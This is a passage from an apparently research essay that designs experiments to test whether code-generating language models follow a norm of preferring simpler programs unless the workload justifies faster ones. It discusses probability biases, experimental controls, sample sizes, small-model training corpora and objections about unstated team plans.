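- Reversed costs: according to the manual of the invented language, adding up a slice takes one step however long it is, while storing a number takes a full second. Building the table would take about 17 minutes, so slicing is better even for ten million queries.

Reversing the costs puts a familiar association in conflict with the reason behind it. *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) uses the same idea to test whether small models have learned a rule about pronouns. After "Tom cried because", the rule favours "he", which is also the more common pronoun in the corpus. After "Sue cried because", the rule favours "she", so only this sentence can distinguish a model that follows the rule from one that repeats the more common word.

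A similar test would work for bugs with known minimal repairs. A tester could tell the model in one prompt that every caller supplies a non-empty list, and in another that programs written by strangers will call the function. Only the second prompt would justify adding a check for an empty list.

### Why raw probabilities mislead

If a model's parameters are public, researchers can compare the probabilities it assigns to the two programs instead of sampling, but this favors the shorter program because a program's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 20-token program has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012, and a 60-token program has a probability of 0.8⁶⁰, or about 0.0000015. The short program is about 7,500 times as likely, even though every token is equally predictable. Averaging over the tokens avoids this problem but favors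 predictable text, which is a weakness of the code-smell score that Velasco and colleagues proposed.

A more basic problem is that the same algorithm can be written in many ways. A programmer can rename a variable, swap two lines or use a different kind of loop without changing the method. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) calls this "program aliasing", where the model's probability is split among programs that do the same thing. Suppose a model would write the slice method in one of 4 ways, each with a probability of 0.1, and the table method in one of 100 ways, each with a probability of 0.006. Any one slice program is about 17 times as likely as any one table program, but the model builds a table 60 percent of the time.

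The same difficulty affects multiple-choice questions. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) noticed that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability although they mean the same thing. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) identifies a case where this competition cannot change which answer ranks first. If the listed answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30, the remaining 0.15 is too little to close the gap. Two whole programs under comparison usually have a tiny share of the total probability, so this guarantee rarely applies to them.

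Probabilities of single tokens can also mislead. Narula and colleagues looked at GPT-4o's token probabilities while it wrote programs for the Fibonacci numbers. When the prompt described the model as a computer science professor, words connected with an advanced matrix method reached peak probabilities between 76 and 99.9 percent in all five runs, but none of the programs used that method.

Researchers should therefore sample complete programs, run them, and classify the working ones by algorithm. Each algorithm's share of the samples then includes every way of writing it, whatever the length. The classification has to use the code's structure or how its running time grows, because programs that use slices and programs that use tables output the same sums.

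Narula and colleagues used an automatic classifier that labels programs by their structure. It was right about 87 percent of the time in a check of 100 programs. Errors at that rate can hide a small effect. If a model picks the simpler program 60 percent of the time, and the classifier mislabels 13 percent of each kind of program, the measured share is 57.4 percent. Counting how often the code reads an item of the list would be more reliable for the range-sum programs. Ten queries of 500 items each require 5,000 reads with slices, but only 1,000 with a table.

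### Controls

Both programs in a pair must be correct, and the researchers should verify this by running them on a large set of inputs. When the model writes the programs itself, the study should report what it attempted as well as what passed, because discarding the failures can create a false appearance of preference. Suppose a model attempts each method half of the time, but 95 percent of its slice programs work and only 60 percent of its table programs do. Slices then make up 61 percent of the working programs, although the model had no preference.

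The model must also be able to write both programs, which researchers can check by asking for each method by name. Results of such checks vary. Jangra and Muresan gave three open models labels for the approach they wanted. The share of matching programs barely changed for the approach a model already used by default, from 91.5 to 93.8 percent, and rose from 15.4 to 34.7 percent for the other approach. Narula and colleagues asked three commercial models for textbook algorithms by name, and 118 of 120 programs used the requested algorithm. Easier tasks and stronger models probably explain much of the difference. In *BigO(Bench)* (2025), the request instead specifies how a program's running time or memory use may grow, and software measures whether the program stays within that limit.

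A model can fail under one prompt and succeed under another, so the ability check should use a direct request. With the professor prompt, GPT-5 tried the matrix method for Fibonacci numbers in four of five runs and failed the tests every time. When the request named the method, all five programs used it and passed. The main analysis should cover only tasks where the model can reliably write both programs in the same dialect, because otherwise a failure to switch could be due to a lack of ability.

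When the model chooses between finished programs, the test needs to present each pair in both orders. Mittal and colleagues found that accuracy across all pairs was 8 to 24 percentage points lower than accuracy on pairs where swapping the options did not change the verdict. For models trained specifically as judges, the gap was 10 to 45 points. Researchers running the test could also let the model answer that the programs are equally good. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* distinguishes answering "equal" in both orders, which suggests real indifference, from answering "equal" in only one. A rating scale would be less useful, because most of the models that Mokhova and colleagues tested gave almost only extreme ratings.

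Neutral changes to the prompt show how much the model's choice of algorithm varies for no reason. Narula and colleagues added team names, project codes and colour themes, none of which should affect the choice. The largest difference among these additions averaged 26 percentage points, with a median of 0. The average partly reflects chance, since it comes from the most extreme of several cues with only five runs each. Still, the effect of workload should be compared with this variation. If changing a team name shifts the choice by 20 points, a 20-point shift between ten queries and ten million is little evidence that the model is responding to the workload.

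For the same reason, the proposed experiment should use several wordings for every condition. In the Fibonacci task, four ways of saying that speed was important led to the matrix method in 14, 15, 17 and 41 percent of programs. The 41 percent figure suggests that wording affects the choice of method, although Narula and colleagues conclude that meaning drives the choice and wording adds almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues tested several wordings of their request to preserve code, and its benefits persisted across them.

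The model shouldn't see any test results while it works. If a slow program hits a time limit and the model then builds a table, the time limit may have caused the switch. The researchers should also use the same version of the model throughout. GPT-4o used the matrix method in two of five runs with the professor prompt, but in none of 20 later runs. Narula and colleagues suspect that the model behind the service had changed.

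### How many tasks the test needs

A simplicity effect of 1.5 to 1 means choosing the simpler program 60 percent of the time when both are equally familiar, against 50 percent for a model with no preference. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the researchers need about 194 independent tasks:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

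The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and the 0.84 to the 80 percent chance of detection. If the classifier is wrong 13 percent of the time, the measured difference shrinks from 10 points to 7.4, and the number of tasks needed rises to about 354.

Repeated samples can't replace separate tasks. A model that slices once in the range-sum task will probably slice again, so ten programs for one task contain much less information than one program for each of ten tasks. If the correlation between answers to the same task is 0.5, 200 programs spread evenly over 20 tasks provide only about as much information as 36 independent observations. Narula and colleagues had 11 tasks and typically 35 runs per condition, which gave them at best a 39 percent chance of detecting a shift of 15 points. Their design was adequate for the very large shifts they report, but it would miss a slight preference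 for simplicity.

### Training models on a known corpus

The researchers can invent unfamiliar code to test a commercial model, but they can't find out how often the familiar code appeared in its training data. They could remove this uncertainty by training small models from scratch. Rubin's experiments kept most of the training mixture fixed and varied the rest, which shows that this kind of comparison is practical for code.

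Li and Sreedhar show that training text can precisely control how often a model follows a rule. They trained models with 11.5 million parameters on children's stories in which they had changed different proportions of "an" to "a" before vowels. In the original text, examples that followed the rule outnumbered those that broke it by 23 to 1, and the models followed it in 96 percent of the difficult cases. They followed it in 67 percent of those cases when the numbers were roughly equal, and in none when the text had no examples that followed the rule. Since nothing else in the text had changed, the decline must have been caused by the change in how often the examples followed the rule.

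The researchers could generate two corpora in the invented language, each with equal numbers of slice and table programs. In the first, the choice between them would be unrelated to the workload, while in the second, slices would go with small jobs and tables with large ones. If only the model trained on the second corpus adapts to the workload, the overall frequency of each program type can't be the reason.

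A model could pass that test by memorising which program goes with which number of queries, so the important result is how it handles a new operation, such as finding the largest item in a range, where large jobs call for a different data structure. A third corpus could add reviewers' comments explaining why a table was or wasn't worth building. If models trained on these comments adapted better to new operations, they would have learned something from the explanations that they didn't learn from the examples alone.

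Results from small models may not apply to large ones. Li and Sreedhar also tested a pronoun rule in public models of different sizes. The smaller models learned the rule and then lost it during training, but models with 410 million parameters or more kept it. So if a small model fails to learn when to prefer simple code, a large one might still learn it. Fine-tuning a larger open model on the same corpora would help test this, although that model would already have habits from its earlier training.

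### Plans that aren't in the code

One objection is that nobody can judge from a program alone whether it is as simple as it should be. Alvarez Vecino (2026) at Answer.AI argues this in *Why LLMs can’t make your code simpler*, drawing on the computer scientist Peter Naur. For Naur, a program is really a "Theory" in its builders' minds, meaning their understanding of what it is for, why it works and which changes would suit it. The code and its documentation record only part of that understanding.

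In Alvarez Vecino's example, a program sends requests to two AI providers, OpenAI and Anthropic, through two almost identical classes (bundles of related code). Merging the classes saves lines and improves most measures of complexity. But if the team expects to drop Anthropic next month, keeping them separate is better, because the team can then delete just one file.

In one real case, Answer.AI replaced the subscription service of Stripe, a payment processor, with its own system, which saves each customer's card and charges it when credit runs low. The new system was about 300 lines long and easy to explain, but the team then discovered that it couldn't charge Indian cards automatically. A language model suggested going back to subscriptions or supporting both systems. The team instead decided to make Indian customers add credit by hand. Alvarez Vecino thinks that a company more concerned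 with sales could reasonably have chosen otherwise.

Menet and colleagues reach a related conclusion mathematically. They analyse a model that revises its code after seeing test results, and show that an ambiguous task description limits how well the model can do, however much feedback it gets. The model can learn from tests whether its code works, but not what the user left out of the description.

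This is a serious problem for studies that score code by length or branching alone, but less so for the workload test, where the relevant plan is in the prompt. The researchers could turn Alvarez Vecino's example into a test of the same kind. In one version, the team will drop a provider next month. In the other, it will keep both and expects to change the shared code often. A model guided by a norm of simplicity should tend to keep the classes apart in the first version and merge them in the second. When the prompt doesn't include the team's plans, asking about them should also count as a good answer.

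Alvarez Vecino accepts that such context can improve a model's choices but doubts that it can convey the team's full experience and judgement. The proposed test can't settle that question because it only measures whether a model responds to reasons it is given, while a maintainer also has to work out which reasons matter.

### Other rules that fit the same choices

Another objection is that any finite set of choices fits many different rules. If a model uses slicing for up to 1,000 queries and builds a table for 100,000 or more, it may be weighing the user's time against the reader's effort, or it may be following the rule "build a table when the number of queries has six or more digits". Collecting more choices of the same kind won't distinguish between these explanations.

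To separate a norm from a learned pattern, researchers can test cases where the two lead to different programs. The rule about digits fails when the workload is written in words, and it gives the wrong program when the manual swaps which operations are fast and which are slow. A more elaborate rule could cover those cases too, but the researchers could then design another case to challenge it. A rule that still works with new data structures, swapped speeds and changes in the team's plans has to take account of much the same things as a programmer who weighs simplicity against speed, so calling it a different rule makes little practical difference.

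This argument only works if the researchers commit to their predictions before seeing the results. Otherwise, they can describe almost any pattern of choices as a sensible response to something in the prompt. Li and Sreedhar recorded their thresholds and predictions in advance and reported the ones that failed, and researchers testing for norms should do the same.

Even then, we are inferring the norm from behaviour. We infer other programmers' standards the same way, though with people we can also draw on a shared background that we don't have with a model.

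### Results that would count for and against a norm

The main explanations lead to different predictions, provided that the prompt doesn't ask for simple or fast code.

| Explanation | Choice between dialects | As the queries increase | With reversed costs and ten million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying common code | Follows the familiar name | Changes only in familiar tasks | Builds a table |
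| Fixed habit of writing short code | Shorter program in both | Keeps slicing | Slices |
| Waiting for instructions | No steady preference for simplicity | Changes only if the prompt asks for speed | No steady preference |
| Lack of ability | Whichever program it can write | Changes little | Whichever program it can write |
| Internalised norm | Simpler program in both | Moves from slices to tables | Slices |

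Identifying a norm requires more than one column. A model that writes short code out of habit, whatever the costs, gives the right answer when the costs are reversed. Only its behaviour with ordinary costs shows that it isn't responding to them.

The best evidence for an internalised norm would be a model that clearly favours simpler code in every dialect and switches to faster code when the workload justifies it, including in operations it has never seen. It should do this both when writing code and when choosing between finished programs. It should also do so late in a long session, since an agent may start out writing simple, efficient code and then stop. A familiarity effect wouldn't rule out a norm, because people also favour what they know. But if familiarity outweighed simplicity by as much as in the first example, the norm would have little influence on what the model writes.

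The evidence would count against a norm if the simplicity effect disappeared once familiarity was controlled for, or if the choice depended on ticket numbers and team names as much as on the workload. These results would be informative only for tasks where the model had written both programs correctly when asked. A model could also pass every part of the test in Python but fail in the invented language, even though it could write both programs there. It would then have learned when programmers prefer simple code in familiar problems, but be unable to apply the same judgement to new ones.
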